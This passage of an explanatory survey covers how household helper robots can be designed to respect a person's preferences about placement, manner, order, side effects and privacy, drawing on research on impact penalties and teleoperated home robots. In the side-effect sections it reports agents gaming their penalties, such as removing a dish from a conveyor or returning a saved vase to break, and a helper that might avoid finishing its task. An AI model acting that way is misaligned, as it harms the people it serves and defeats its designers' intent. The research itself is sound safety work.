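Fashae, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go*, describe a person's taste with four weights instead. The weights say how much she cares about putting things where they fit the space, keeping often-used things within reach, grouping things that belong together, and putting things where most people would expect them. In an online study, 63 participants arranged objects in pictures of a kitchen and a living room and rated their agreement with twelve statements about their choices. A planner can then score an arrangement X for a person with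 weights w:

R(X; w) = w₁f₁(X) + w₂f₂(X) + w₃f₃(X) + w₄f₄(X)

Each f is a score between 0 and 1. The score for keeping often-used things within reach is

f₂(X) = 1 − (1/N) Σ (uᵢ/u_max − αⱼ)²

where N is the number of objects, uᵢ is how often Alice uses object i, u_max is the highest of these frequencies, and αⱼ, from 0 to 1, is how accessible the object's place is. Suppose she uses a plate seven times a week and a wine glass once, and has an open rack (accessibility 0.9) and a high shelf (0.2). These numbers are invented. With the plate on the rack and the glass on the shelf, f₂ is about 0.99. If they swap places, it falls to about 0.39.

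Fashae and colleagues report that arrangements planned with participants' own weights came close to those the participants had made. Their planner represents where Alice wants her plates much better than a Watch-And-Help helper does, but it ignores when and how they get there, because it treats every sequence of actions that leads to the same layout as equivalent.

Li, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *In-situ Value-aligned Human-Robot Interactions with Physical Constraints*, also deal only with preferences about outcomes. In their system, a person can tell the robot what she wants or move things around herself. A language model turns these changes into general preferences, such as laying everything flat on the table instead of stacking it, and applies them to later tasks. They keep preferences as text because they think converting them into predicates or constraints often loses some of their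 variety. But text is harder for a program to check, and part of their evaluation relied on people scoring pictures of the final scene from 0 to 10.

### How the helper moves

How carefully a helper carries an object, how high, and how far from other objects all depend on the path of the movement. In Watch-And-Help, grabbing a plate is a single action, and the simulator doesn't record where Bob puts his thumb. A goal or reward can refer to such details only if the simulator or the robot's sensors record them.

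Once they do, a designer can use a numerical constraint. One of Gerevini and Long's examples requires a rover's energy to stay above 5 units at all times, and a household version might require Bob to keep plates at least 20 centimetres from the vase. But a hard limit treats 19 centimetres as a failure and 21 as perfectly fine. A reward that falls gradually as a plate gets closer to the vase may match Alice's concern better.

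Robots can also learn manner from demonstrations. In *Self-Labeled Preference Transfer for Steerable Robot Manipulation*, Hong, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction into movements. The instruction can end with a preference, such as grasping the cup low. The researchers wanted the robot to keep following such preferences after it learned a new task from demonstrations without preference labels.

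Their method first trains the model on labelled tasks to follow a preference and to recognise which preference a demonstration shows. The model then labels the demonstrations of the new task, and the robot trains on them with those labels. The labels were right 96.4 percent of the time. For comparison, the researchers trained another model on the labelled tasks and then fine-tuned it on the new task with the plain instruction.

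In simulation, the plainly fine-tuned model succeeded in 88.0 percent of runs and the new method in 89.2 percent. Anyone comparing only these success rates would conclude that the two robots were about equally good. But they differed greatly in how often they did the job in the manner requested:

| Preference | Choice | Plain fine-tuning (%) | New method (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp height | low or high on the object | 59 | 90 |
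| Release height | low or high | 53 | 81 |
| Clearance | narrow or wide detour around an obstacle | 57 | 75 |
| Grasp direction | from the side or from the top | 61 | 90 |
| Placement | centre or corner | 67 | 83 |
| Average | | 59.4 | 83.8 |

(The abstract gives the new method's average as 84.8 percent, but the five rows average 83.8.)

A robot that ignores the command would score about 50 percent, because a fixed threshold separates the two choices and the researchers tested both commands equally often. A robot that always grasps low, for example, is right for one command and wrong for the other. Plain fine-tuning scored 59.4 percent, only slightly better than having no control over manner.

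In a further test on placement and grasp height, the new method's model, after training on the labelled tasks, followed preferences on the new tasks in 80 and 88 percent of runs. Plain fine-tuning of this model on the new tasks reduced these figures to 52 and 50 percent, while task success stayed about the same or rose. Fine-tuning therefore erased the robot's response to the preferences, and measuring task success alone would not have revealed the loss.

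With the new method, a real robot arm that pushed bowls and played billiards followed the requested manner in 37 of 40 trials, compared with 21 of 40 with plain fine-tuning. In simulated runs with two preferences at once, the method satisfied both in 93.8 percent of runs, compared with the roughly 25 percent expected from ignoring the command.

Hong and colleagues used a fixed vocabulary with two options for each preference, and the demonstrations had to include both, so Alice couldn't ask for "a bit lower than last time". They also measured the robot's compliance automatically, so the study doesn't show whether people would be satisfied. Following the clearance command 75 percent of the time may be acceptable around a table leg but not around a valuable vase.

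### Ways to find out how someone wants a job done

Alice may not be able to say how high Bob should carry a plate, but she can push his arm down when it is too high. Bajcsy, Losey, O'Malley and Dragan proposed learning from such pushes in 2017. A robot would normally give way and then return to its original plan. They treated the push as evidence that its objective was wrong. Written for a reward, their update is

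θ_new = θ_old + α [Φ(corrected path) − Φ(planned path)]

where Φ lists measurable features of a path, θ gives each feature a weight, and α sets how much the robot learns from one push. Suppose Alice's push lowers the average height from 40 to 20 centimetres and, without her meaning it, brings the plate from 30 to 25 centimetres from the vase. With α = 0.1, both sets of numbers invented, the weight on height falls by 2 and the weight on distance from the vase falls by 0.5. Bob now carries plates lower, as she wanted, but he also has a slight preference for passing closer to the vase.

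Each source of information about manner has its own costs and gaps:

| Method | Effort | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Someone writes each condition and, if it can give way, a weight. | Cases nobody foresaw, and degrees between pass and fail |
| Physical corrections | Alice has to be there and intervene. | Features the robot doesn't measure, and which change she intended |
| Demonstrations | Someone shows the task many times, in each manner. | Whether a manner was deliberate or accidental |
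| Language | Alice says a sentence. | Whatever she leaves unsaid or the robot has no words for |

Language takes the least effort at the moment of use, but someone must first collect and label demonstrations. Hong and colleagues used 200 labelled demonstrations for each of eight tasks to teach the robot a single choice, such as whether to grasp low or high. Each new task needed another 100 demonstrations, which people did not have to label. Using the recogniser's labels for these, the robot followed the placement command in 83 percent of runs and the grasp-height command in 90 percent. When people labelled all 100, the figures rose to 98 and 96 percent. With only ten demonstrations, all labelled, they were 75 and 86 percent.

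A short instruction can also leave out too much. Chang and colleagues classed "Set the table for dinner" as impossible to resolve without asking, because it doesn't say how many people are eating or at which table. People can also compare pairs of robot behaviours and pick the one they prefer, but Li and colleagues object that this takes a lot of data and tends to capture shared preferences rather than one person's.

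In a home, it seems sensible to write rules for the few things that must not go wrong, because a program can check rules, and to let Alice adjust the rest by speaking to the robot or pushing it.

### When an order makes help worse

Requiring an order rules out some of the plans Alice and Bob could otherwise use, so it can never make their fastest plan faster. Whether it slows them down depends on how strictly the designer writes the order. In an invented example, clearing the candles takes 20 steps, fetching and placing the plates takes 40, and the wine glass takes 30. Only one person can work on each job. Alice needs 90 steps if she works alone.

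If the only condition is that the candles are cleared before a plate is put down, Bob can start fetching the plates immediately. Alice clears the candles by step 20 and goes on to bring the glass, while Bob puts down the first plate at step 25. They finish in 50 steps, a speedup of 0.8, which is the best they could do even with no required order. Alice doesn't care when the glass arrives, but if they must finish the candles before starting on the plates, and finish the plates before starting on the glass, they need 90 steps and Bob's help saves no time.

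The format used to specify an order can add conditions that nobody wanted. To make the language model's job easier, Chang and colleagues had it sort propositions into groups, each of which must be complete before the next. The candles have to be in an earlier group than the plates, but the glass must be in a group too. If it is grouped with the plates, it can't arrive before the candles leave. If it is grouped with the candles, it can't arrive after the plates. A group of its own would also fix its place in the order. Every grouping therefore fails some runs that Alice would have been happy with. A constraint that only puts the candles before the plates avoids this, and PARTNR's evaluation programs can represent it. Chang and colleagues considered groups sufficient for their own tasks.

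Hard constraints can also keep Bob from achieving the goal. If the candles must reach the sideboard first but the sideboard is full, Bob can't put out the plates without breaking the rule. Alice may also forget her own rule and put a plate down while the candles are still on the table. The automaton then permanently records the rule as broken, so a reward given only for success gives Bob no reason to finish setting the table. With a weighted preference, the penalty for that plate stays the same whatever he does next, so he still gains by clearing the candles and bringing the second plate.

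## Limiting side effects on the rest of the home

Bob can bring the plates in the right order, carry them at the right height, and still leave the vase on the floor and the stove on. None of this conflicts with a placement goal, which covers only the objects on its list. A goal for two plates and one wine glass covers three objects, and homes contain many more. Three of the activities that Srivastava and colleagues used to time their simulator had scenes with 134, 144 and 216 objects.

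People leave the other objects off the list because they assume a helper will mostly leave them alone. That assumption is hard to write as a rule. "Nothing else may change" would stop Bob from moving a pile of bowls to reach the plates. A ban on changes he can't reverse is also too strict, as Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) show in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* with the example of an omelette. Making one requires breaking eggs, so the ban would forbid it however much people wanted it. Krakovna and colleagues want a rule that lets an agent break the eggs but makes it go around a vase in its way.

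A designer can measure how much the helper disturbs the rest of the home, penalize it for the disturbance, have it infer which changes matter to Alice, or have it ask her.

### Measuring the disturbance

BEHAVIOR, Srivastava and colleagues' benchmark, measures disarrangement in two ways. Kinematic disarrangement, D_K, is the displacement that the robot causes in the environment. Logical disarrangement, D_L, is the number of changes it causes in the logical state, such as whether an item is "on top of" another or "soaked". Under the rules on the project's documentation page, *Metrics*, all changes to one item's location count together as one unit, and changes such as wetting an item or switching on a stove also count.

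We can calculate either measure by comparing the start of the episode with the end, or by adding up the changes in between. In an invented example, Bob carries two plates and a wine glass 3 metres each. He also carries a vase 2 metres out of the way and later brings it back. D_K is 13 metres if we add up all the movement and 9 metres if we compare only start and end. D_L between start and end is 3, and would have been 4 if he had left the vase on the floor.

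These totals include the plates and the glass, so a robot can get the best score, zero, by doing nothing. BEHAVIOR addresses this by comparing the robot with people who did the same activity in virtual reality, since they also had to move the plates.

Comparing the home only at the start and end of an episode misses some hazards. At the end, the software reports logical disarrangement relative to the start, but not its sum over time. If Bob switches the stove on, leaves it burning beside a tea towel for an hour and then switches it off, the stove adds nothing to the reported figure.

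In 2021 both disarrangement measures ranked below the success score, as "efficiency" metrics alongside time and distance travelled. The project's 2025 competition, the BEHAVIOR Challenge, dropped them but kept time, distance and hand movement as secondary metrics. The 2026 *Evaluation and Rules* rank entries by the share of goal predicates that hold at the end of each episode, averaged over 100 tasks, and use the same three secondary metrics only to break ties. A robot that knocks over a lamp on its way loses no points unless the lamp is part of the goal, and it could win a tie if that route is shorter. A viewer might notice the fallen lamp in the head and wrist camera video that teams must submit, but this would not affect the score.

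### Charging the helper for each change

NOPA, the helper that Puig and colleagues built for Online Watch-And-Help, includes disturbance in the formula that it plans with. Bob considers each relation e that he could bring about next, such as a plate on the dinner table, and gives it a value:

V(e) = w_r · p(e) · max(L_A(e) − L_B(e), 0) − w_c · L_B(e) − w_m · [D(s⁰, ŝ(e)) − D(s⁰, sᵗ)]

Here L_A(e) and L_B(e) are the numbers of steps that Alice and Bob would each need to bring about e. Bob keeps 20 guesses about Alice's goal and next moves, and p(e) is the share of those guesses that include e. D measures the difference between two states of the home. The state is s⁰ at the start, sᵗ now, and ŝ(e) once e holds. The last term is therefore the extra change that Bob would add. The weights w_r, w_c and w_m are 1, 1 and 5.

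Suppose that 9 of the 20 guesses include another plate on the table, so p(e) is 0.45. Alice would need 40 steps to fetch it and Bob 10, and fetching it adds one change (all invented numbers). Without the last term the value is

0.45 × 30 − 10 = 3.5

and with it the value is 3.5 − 5 = −1.5. Bob can always pick a relation that already holds, which takes no steps, changes nothing and is worth 0. So he fetches the plate if the formula ignores disturbance and waits if it doesn't. In this example the term raises the probability he needs before acting from one third to one half.

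The term can also lead Bob to return things he no longer needs. With these weights, removing one change is worth five of his steps. If he is holding a spare fork and its drawer is 3 steps away, returning it removes one change, for a value of 5 − 3 = 2. If the drawer is 8 steps away, the value is −3 and he has no reason to go.

Puig and colleagues tested the term by setting its weight to zero. The helper then made 11.2 percent more unnecessary changes, and the speedup was about the same or slightly smaller, so the term did not slow the task in this test. They report the increase only as a percentage, which makes it hard to judge how much extra mess the helper made.

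The formula's weakness is that it penalizes all changes of the same size equally. A fork on the worktop and a vase on the floor each get a penalty of 5, though Alice might not notice the fork and might be very upset about the vase. It also penalizes changes she wants, so the plate in the example gets a penalty of 5 even if it is one of the two she needs.

A designer can set a separate price for each object. The weighted preferences of PDDL3, described earlier for the order of the work, can do this in a symbolic planner, which works with predicates rather than camera images. In an invented case the planner would minimise

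steps + 60 × (vase not in its place at the end) + 1 × (fork not in its place at the end).

Bob would then take up to 60 extra steps to leave the vase where it belongs, but only one to leave the fork. There would be no penalty for moving the plates and glasses named in the goal to the table. But someone has to set the penalty for each object, and there may be 200 objects in the home.

### Charging by how hard a change is to undo

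Krakovna and colleagues, at DeepMind, looked for a price that nobody has to set by hand. Their measure, relative reachability, depends on which situations the agent could still bring about. Let R(x; y) be 1 if the agent can get from state x to state y and 0 if it can't. The penalty for being in state s rather than in a comparison state s′ is

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0)

where the sum runs over all states y and |S| is their number. It is the share of all possible states that were within reach from s′ and no longer are. (A second version lets R fall gradually with the number of steps needed, so that slow repairs also cost something.) The agent's total reward is its task reward minus β times this penalty. With a suitable β the reward for the omelette outweighs the loss of the eggs, while the few steps saved by walking through the vase don't outweigh the loss of the vase.

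Suppose the vase is the only thing in a home that can change, and it has four possible states: on the table, on the sideboard, on the floor, or broken. If Bob moves it to the floor, all four states remain reachable, so the penalty is 0. If he breaks it, three of the four become unreachable, so the penalty is 0.75. The measure therefore distinguishes a misplaced fork from a broken vase without using any information about Alice.

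Relative reachability is less good at reflecting how many vases the agent breaks. Krakovna and colleagues criticise an older measure, which depends only on whether the agent could return to the comparison state, because it gives the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. Relative reachability does give a higher penalty for breaking a second vase, but not much higher. With two vases of this kind there are 16 states. Breaking one leaves 4 within reach, for a penalty of 0.75, and breaking both leaves 1, for a penalty of about 0.94. With five vases, breaking the last one would add about 0.003. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states that people value, perhaps learned from human feedback, and this would help here too.

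A reversible change can also be harmful. Bob can close cupboard doors, so in the simple version there is no penalty for leaving them all open, even if he never closes them.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, use a broader measure called attainable utility preservation. The designer gives the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions, which are other tasks it might have had. Q_i(s, a) is the total reward the agent could still collect on task i after taking action a in state s, and ∅ is the action of doing nothing. The agent then works for

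R(s, a) − λ · Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)| / Σ Q_i(s, ∅)

where R is the reward for its real task. Suppose there are two auxiliary tasks, arranging flowers and serving soup, and Bob could earn 10 on each if he did nothing (invented numbers). Breaking the vase cuts the flower task to 0 and leaves the soup alone. The fraction is 10/20, and with λ = 0.67, the default in their experiments, Bob loses 0.335. He would lose almost nothing for moving a fork.

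The auxiliary tasks don't have to resemble anything Alice wants. Turner and colleagues generated theirs at random, and in their small grid environments five were enough to prevent the side effects. A broken or jammed object interferes with many tasks, so even a few chosen at random are likely to include some that need the object.

The weight λ must be chosen carefully. When it was above 1, their agent never finished its task, because reaching the goal ended the episode and left it unable to earn anything on the auxiliary tasks. Success was therefore worth 1 − λ, which is negative when λ is above 1. A Watch-And-Help episode also ends at success, so a Bob trained this way could avoid ever putting the last plate on the table. Designers usually fix λ in advance, though *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts it during operation to limit the long-run rate of undesirable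 outcomes.

Both measures also depend on what the agent can do, and Bob's reach may differ from Alice's. If he puts her everyday plates on the top shelf, he can fetch them as easily as before, so the penalty is close to zero, but she now needs a stool. A designer could instead calculate the values for Alice's abilities and tasks, but that would require a model of both.

### Choosing what to compare the home with

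Every penalty of this kind needs a baseline, the state of the home that counts as undisturbed. Three baselines are common, and each can lead Bob to make a different kind of mistake. The household examples here are invented.

| Baseline | Bob compares the home with | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | the home as he found it | Alice is about to eat a slice of cake, and he takes it away so that it stays uneaten. |
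| Inaction | the home as it would be if he had done nothing all along | He takes a cake out of the oven in time, collects the reward, and puts it back to burn. |
| Stepwise inaction | the home as it would be if he had skipped only his latest action | He pays nothing for damage that would also have happened if he had stopped still. |

Krakovna and colleagues tested a version of the cake problem in a small grid world where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person. The agent can reach its own goal just as quickly whether or not it interferes. An agent with no penalty mostly left the dish alone, but adding a relative reachability or attainable utility penalty with the starting-state baseline made the agent take the dish off the belt.

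NOPA also measures change from the starting state. Read literally, its formula gives Bob credit for undoing Alice's work. If she has put the wine glass on the table and its cupboard is 3 steps away, Bob earns 5 − 3 = 2 for carrying it back, the same as for returning the spare fork. Puig and colleagues describe the helper returning only things the task no longer needs, so their program may prevent him from undoing her work in a way the formula doesn't show.

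The inaction baseline avoids the sushi problem, because the person would have eaten the dish anyway. But in another test, where the agent earned its reward by saving a vase from falling off the end of a conveyor belt, several versions of the penalty made it put the vase back on the belt afterwards. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the agent was penalized for as long as the vase stayed intact.

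Turner and colleagues introduced stepwise inaction to remove this incentive. It penalizes the agent for each action only once, when the agent acts. Some damage comes later, so the penalty has to include predicted effects. If Bob sets a plastic bowl on a hot ring, the bowl is still whole at the next step. The method therefore compares two predicted futures in which he stands still from then on, one with the bowl on the ring and one without.

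Attainable utility preservation with this baseline passed all five of Turner and colleagues' grid tests. It failed two of them with the starting-state baseline and one with the inaction baseline. But the agent that passed all five planned with a perfect model of its world, and a helper in a real home has no such model of Alice.

Doing nothing can be dangerous. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road. If it did nothing, the car would crash and the coffee in it would spill anyway, so the agent is not penalized for spilling the coffee. Similarly, Bob would drop a full tray if he switched off while carrying it. A better default might be to put the tray down first, but a designer would have to define such a default for each kind of work.

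These experiments all used small grids, and a home has far more possible states. Twenty movable objects with ten possible places each give 10²⁰ arrangements, and the exact form of relative reachability compares every pair of states. Attainable utility preservation should scale better because it needs only one value function for each auxiliary task.

### Reading Alice's wishes from the state of the home

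A helper might learn what to protect by looking at how Alice keeps her home. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019), by Rohin Shah and colleagues, points out that people have usually acted in a place before the robot arrives, so the condition of the place is evidence of what they want. Their algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, infers which rewards would have led a person to leave the place as the robot finds it.

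A simplified calculation with invented rates shows how Bob can infer what Alice cares about from the state of her home. A tall vase has stood beside the route from her kitchen to her dining table for 30 days. Suppose that someone who didn't care about the vase would knock it over on one day in ten, and someone careful on one day in a hundred. The probability that it would still be standing is 0.9³⁰, or about 0.04, if Alice is indifferent to it, and 0.99³⁰, or about 0.74, if she is careful. If Bob initially thought both equally likely, he should now be about 95 percent sure that Alice takes care of the vase. A fork on the worktop is much weaker evidence, since it could easily lie there whether or not she cared about forks.

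This gives Bob different penalties for the vase and the fork without anyone having to write them down. He can also learn from the state of the home what to do, not just what to avoid. If every plate he finds is clean and stacked by size, Alice probably wants the next one clean and stacked too.

The method assumes that people have already arranged the home as they like it when Bob first sees it. That assumption is wrong on the morning after a party, when he might conclude that Alice likes glasses on the floor. Krakovna and colleagues point out that the method again uses the starting state as the baseline, so they expect it to interfere when other people are changing things, as with the sushi. The method also needs a list of features, such as whether a vase is intact, and Turner and colleagues note that it assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of them. If Alice minds one open cupboard a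 little and six open cupboards very much, a single weight per open cupboard can't represent her preference.

### Asking before changing something

Bob could also treat every change as forbidden until Alice allows it. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018) take this approach in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*. They describe the home as a set of features, some of which the person has said the agent may change. The agent plans within those limits and can ask about features the person hasn't mentioned. In their example, a person tells a robot to turn off a switch in a room with doors, boxes and a carpet.

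Alice won't want to answer a question about every object, so the agent has to choose which questions to ask. Zhang, Durfee and Singh use minimax regret. For each possible question, the agent works out how much worse it could still do, at most, than if it knew all her answers. It then asks the question for which that worst-case loss is smallest.

In this invented example, Bob needs 80 steps if he touches nothing extra, 60 if he may move the vase and 70 if he may move a chair. He can ask about only one of the two objects.

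| Question | Worst case | Steps taken | Best possible | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May I move the vase? | She says no, but wouldn't have minded about the chair. | 80 | 70 | 10 |
| May I move the chair? | She says no, but wouldn't have minded about the vase. | 80 | 60 | 20 |

The helper should ask about the vase. A shorter version of the paper reports that the algorithm finds such questions much faster than a more exhaustive search, and that its questions are better than those chosen by the best known heuristic.

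Sometimes Bob can't finish without changing something she hasn't allowed. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, by the same researchers, addresses this case. Its agent asks about as few side effects as possible until it finds a safe plan or proves that there isn't one.

Asking means Bob doesn't have to guess, but it also has a baseline, since every feature that Alice hasn't released must stay as it is. If Bob followed this rule strictly, he would leave a dripping tap alone until she answered. Each question also takes some of her time. If she would say yes about the vase three times in ten, asking saves 0.3 × 20 = 6 steps on average, which is worth it if the question inconveniences her as much as 2 steps would, but not if it inconveniences her as much as 10.

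A helper can ask only about effects it knows of. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) considers an agent that dirties a rug by pushing a box across it. The agent's model of the task doesn't include this effect, so the agent can't ask about it or penalise it. The paper proposes that the agent learn from the person's reaction afterwards, or that someone change the surroundings. Alice could roll up the rug before Bob starts, or lock her grandmother's plates in a cabinet, without changing his objective.

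### When Alice no longer knows where things are

Bob can leave Alice with a false belief without damaging anything. Suppose she saw her reading glasses in the left-hand drawer this morning, and Bob moves them to the right-hand drawer while looking for a tablecloth. He can move them back in a few steps, so a penalty based on reachability is close to zero, and D_L rises by one, as it would if he had moved a fork. But in the evening Alice looks for her glasses in the left-hand drawer, doesn't find them, and searches the house.

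Alice's loss is the number of steps she takes to find them, minus the number she would have taken if Bob had left them alone. If searching each place takes 5 steps and the right-hand drawer is the fourth place she tries, she takes 20 steps instead of 5, so her false belief adds 15 steps (these numbers are also invented). If she had watched him move them, she would have gone straight to the right-hand drawer and lost nothing. As with the searched drawer, the home is in the same state whether or not she watched, so a longer list wouldn't help. The helper needs a record of what Alice believes, or at least of what she has seen.

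Speedup measures part of the loss. If Bob moves the wine glass behind Alice's back, she may search longer and the episode may take more steps. But speedup misses the time she spends looking for the reading glasses, because they aren't on the list and she looks for them only after the episode is over. NOPA's model can't represent the problem, because it assumes that Alice and Bob can both see the complete state of the home, so neither can be wrong about where anything is. Puig and colleagues plan to extend it to homes that are only partly visible.

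Some false beliefs are dangerous. Alice turned the stove off an hour ago and believes it is still off. If Bob has since turned it on to warm the plates, she may put a tea towel on it. This can happen even if she told him last week that he could use the stove, because she may not know that he is using it now.

Bob can avoid most of these losses with little effort. He can put things back before she needs them, or move them while she is watching. He can also tell her "your glasses are in the right-hand drawer", which might take one step of her attention instead of the 15 she would otherwise lose. He doesn't need to report every fork, but he should mention things she is likely to look for, and tell her about anything that could hurt her as soon as he changes it.

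## Limiting what the helper looks at, records and passes on

While Bob searches for the wine glass, he may learn things Alice would rather keep private, as he did when he saw the letters in her desk drawer. No goal predicate describes what he knows.

Whether Alice minds depends on more than whether the letters are secret. Suppose one of them is from her hospital. Her doctor already knows what it says, and she might ask Bob to read it to her if she has mislaid her glasses. But she would object if he read it aloud in front of her dinner guests, or if a copy reached her employer. Helen Nissenbaum named this idea contextual integrity in 2004. *Measuring Physical-World Privacy Awareness of Large Language Models* (Shen, Li and Li, 2025) explains that, on this view, privacy means that information flows in ways that suit the setting, and secrecy is only one way to achieve that. To judge a flow, we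 need to know whom the information is about, what kind it is, who passes it on, who receives it and on what terms, none of which is in a list of plates and glasses.

Information is only part of privacy. *Privacy Sensitive Robotics* (2018) also lists physical, psychological and social privacy. If Bob walks into the bathroom while Alice is showering, he intrudes on her even if his cameras are off.

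### How the score rewards opening drawers

In Watch-And-Help, Bob can help Alice by opening containers where she can see inside. Puig and colleagues call this the main reason even a Bob who acts at random sometimes speeds her up. A Bob who searches sensibly also has to open containers, and the score treats a bedroom drawer the same as a kitchen cupboard.

Suppose Bob thinks there is a 0.1 chance that the wine glass is in Alice's bedroom drawer. Looking there takes 2 steps and saves 40 if the glass is there (all numbers in this example are invented). On average he gains

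0.1 × 40 − 2 = 2 steps,

so he opens the drawer. If the designer adds a privacy cost worth 3 steps, the value falls to 2 − 3 = −1 and he leaves it closed.

That privacy cost may only delay Bob. Suppose the glass was equally likely to be in any of ten places, and finding it in the drawer would save 40 steps. Once Bob has ruled out three of the other places, the chance that it is in the drawer rises to 1/7, so opening the drawer is worth 40/7 − 5, or about 0.7 steps, and he opens it. Even if he were certain the glass was there, opening the drawer would be worth only 40 − 2 = 38 steps before the privacy cost. A privacy cost above 38 would therefore always keep him out, but a ban is simpler if Alice never wants him to look.

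The ban has to be on Bob seeing the diary, because a rule that the drawer is always closed would be broken whenever Alice opened it herself, and it wouldn't stop Bob from looking over her shoulder. A simulator that computes what each agent can see could record whether the diary was ever in Bob's view.

A penalty for changes that are hard to undo doesn't protect the diary if it covers only the state of the home, because Bob can undo his change by closing the drawer. If the penalty also covers his recordings, it applies to a picture he can't delete, just as it applies to a broken vase. Even if he can delete the picture, doing so doesn't help once a person has seen it.

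### Keeping the helper out of rooms and containers

In this example the ban slows the job only slightly. Bob gives up a search that would have saved 2 steps on average, so the job takes 62 steps instead of 60. If Alice needs 100 steps alone, the speedup falls from 0.67 to 0.61. She could avoid even that loss by telling him that she keeps no glasses in the bedroom, because he would then have no reason to look there during this task.

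Keeping a robot out of a room is a much bigger drawback when it has work to do there. NEO, a humanoid home robot from the company 1X, lets its owner mark places it must not enter, such as a bedroom or bathroom. As smartmania.cz's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* points out, the robot will then never clean that bathroom, even when it is working on its own. Alice could let it in only when nobody is in there, but then she would have to put away anything she didn't want it to see.

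### Blurring what a remote operator sees

Some home robots need a remote operator to steer them through difficult jobs. An operator moving plates needs to see them but doesn't need to read the letters beside them. In *The Privacy-Utility Tradeoff for Remotely Teleoperated Robots*, Butler, Huang and colleagues (2015) tested how much detail a designer can remove from the video before the operator's work suffers.

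They first asked 50 people what would concern them about such a robot, without mentioning privacy. Privacy came up most often, in 44 percent of answers, followed by harm to people or property, in 36 percent. In a second survey, 47 people rated pictures of household objects under four filters. These participants were most comfortable with filters that merge neighbouring pixels of similar colour into patches, which keeps an object's outline but makes text unreadable. One version also changes the colours to make familiar brands harder to recognise.

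Eighteen people then operated a real robot and had four minutes to put three objects into a box. Each person used three views: clear video, a version with the patches and changed colours, and one that showed only plain boxes in place of the objects. After each round they answered questions about what they had seen. They then used the robot again, this time trying to find out as much as possible.

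The patched view had only small drawbacks in this task. Operators rated it 0.67 points harder to use than clear video, but 2.06 points better for privacy when they were trying to pry. The number of objects they put in the box did not differ significantly between the two views, although a study of 18 people could easily miss a moderate difference. The plain boxes were harder to work with at first, but operators did much better with them after practice.

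When operators tried to pry, they pushed objects around to see the labels and held things up to the camera. This doubled their scores on the questions when the video was clear, but the gain was not significant with either filtered view. Since an operator can move things to get a better look, a designer should test a filter against someone who is trying to defeat it.

Butler and colleagues tested only one task, and other tasks may need the details that the filter removes. An operator who sees patches in the wrong colours may not be able to tell Alice's everyday plates from her grandmother's, so protecting Alice's privacy could put the heirlooms at risk. The study didn't measure accidental damage. In the second survey, 59 percent of people were willing to show clearer pictures in some cases, for example if certain objects stayed hidden or the operator asked first.

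People also found it hard to say in advance what they would mind. The second group, who saw pictures, were significantly more concerned about a credit card, a pair of trousers and a messy room than the first group, who only read the words. Butler and colleagues therefore recommend asking people about pictures of their own homes. A designer who asks Alice whether she minds the helper searching a drawer should show her the drawer with her own things in it.

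### Who is operating the robot

1X opened orders for its robot NEO in October 2025, at $20,000 or $499 a month. NEO is meant to do basic chores by itself, but for a job it hasn't learned, the owner can book a session in which a 1X employee in the United States controls it using a virtual-reality headset. The operator sees the home through two wide-angle cameras in the robot's head and, according to BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*, can also hear what is going on.

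The owner has to approve each connection by the operator, and rings on the robot's head change colour while the operator is connected. 1X also promises to blur people in the picture, but smartmania.cz notes that this leaves the dishes in the sink and the letters on the table visible.

In July 2026, chip.pl's *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* (2026) predicted that 1X's NEO robot would be in American homes by the end of the year, with operators taking over the more complicated work. It also warned that hackers would want access to a machine with cameras and hands. By late October, NEO was on sale, but an operator in a headset still controlled it, according to Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026).

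For now, refusing an operator means giving up most of the difficult jobs. But accepting one doesn't guarantee much help. In an early press trial, with a person controlling every movement, NEO took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to fold one piece of clothing.

Supporters of these robots reasonably compare the operator to a housekeeper or a plumber, who also sees the inside of the home, but a housekeeper doesn't normally send video of the visit to her employer. It also matters who the operator is. *Framing Effects on Privacy Concerns about a Home Telepresence Robot* reports four studies in which people read a short introduction and then judged animated videos of a remotely operated robot in a home. Their judgements changed greatly depending on whether the introduction described the operator as a stranger or as someone close. The privacy penalty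 for letting somebody see the bedroom therefore has to depend on who is watching.

Owners also want to set these limits themselves. *Control Matters in Elder Care Technology* describes a survey of 825 Americans, 496 of them over 64, about technology that monitors people who need care. Most respondents rated each of five proposed controls very or extremely important, and their comfort with the technology depended on having such options.

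### What the robot keeps

In December 2022, MIT Technology Review reported that contract workers had posted pictures taken by test versions of iRobot's Roomba vacuum cleaner in private social media groups, including one of a woman on the toilet. The robots had taken the pictures in 2020, and the workers' job was to label them for training. iRobot said that the people testing the robots had agreed in writing to share data with the company. That agreement covered sending pictures from the home to iRobot, but hardly covered workers posting them online. If the vacuum were scored only on whether the floor was clean, the leak would not have affected its score.

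A robot that stores nothing can't leak old pictures. Butler and colleagues suggest the milder measure of storing only filtered pictures, so that a security breach reveals less. Either measure could leave the manufacturer with less training data. smartmania.cz reports that every session with an operator helps train the model underlying 1X's NEO robot. It also reports that 1X's founder, Bernt Børnich, describes a kind of social contract in which people who buy the robot in 2026 provide data from their homes. Sharing is optional, and 1X promises that the robot will work without it.

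If data from the evening when an operator laid Alice's table isn't shared, NEO may not be able to learn from it, and Alice may need an operator again for the next dinner. Keeping less data could then mean that strangers look into her home more often.

### People who don't hide and people who never agreed

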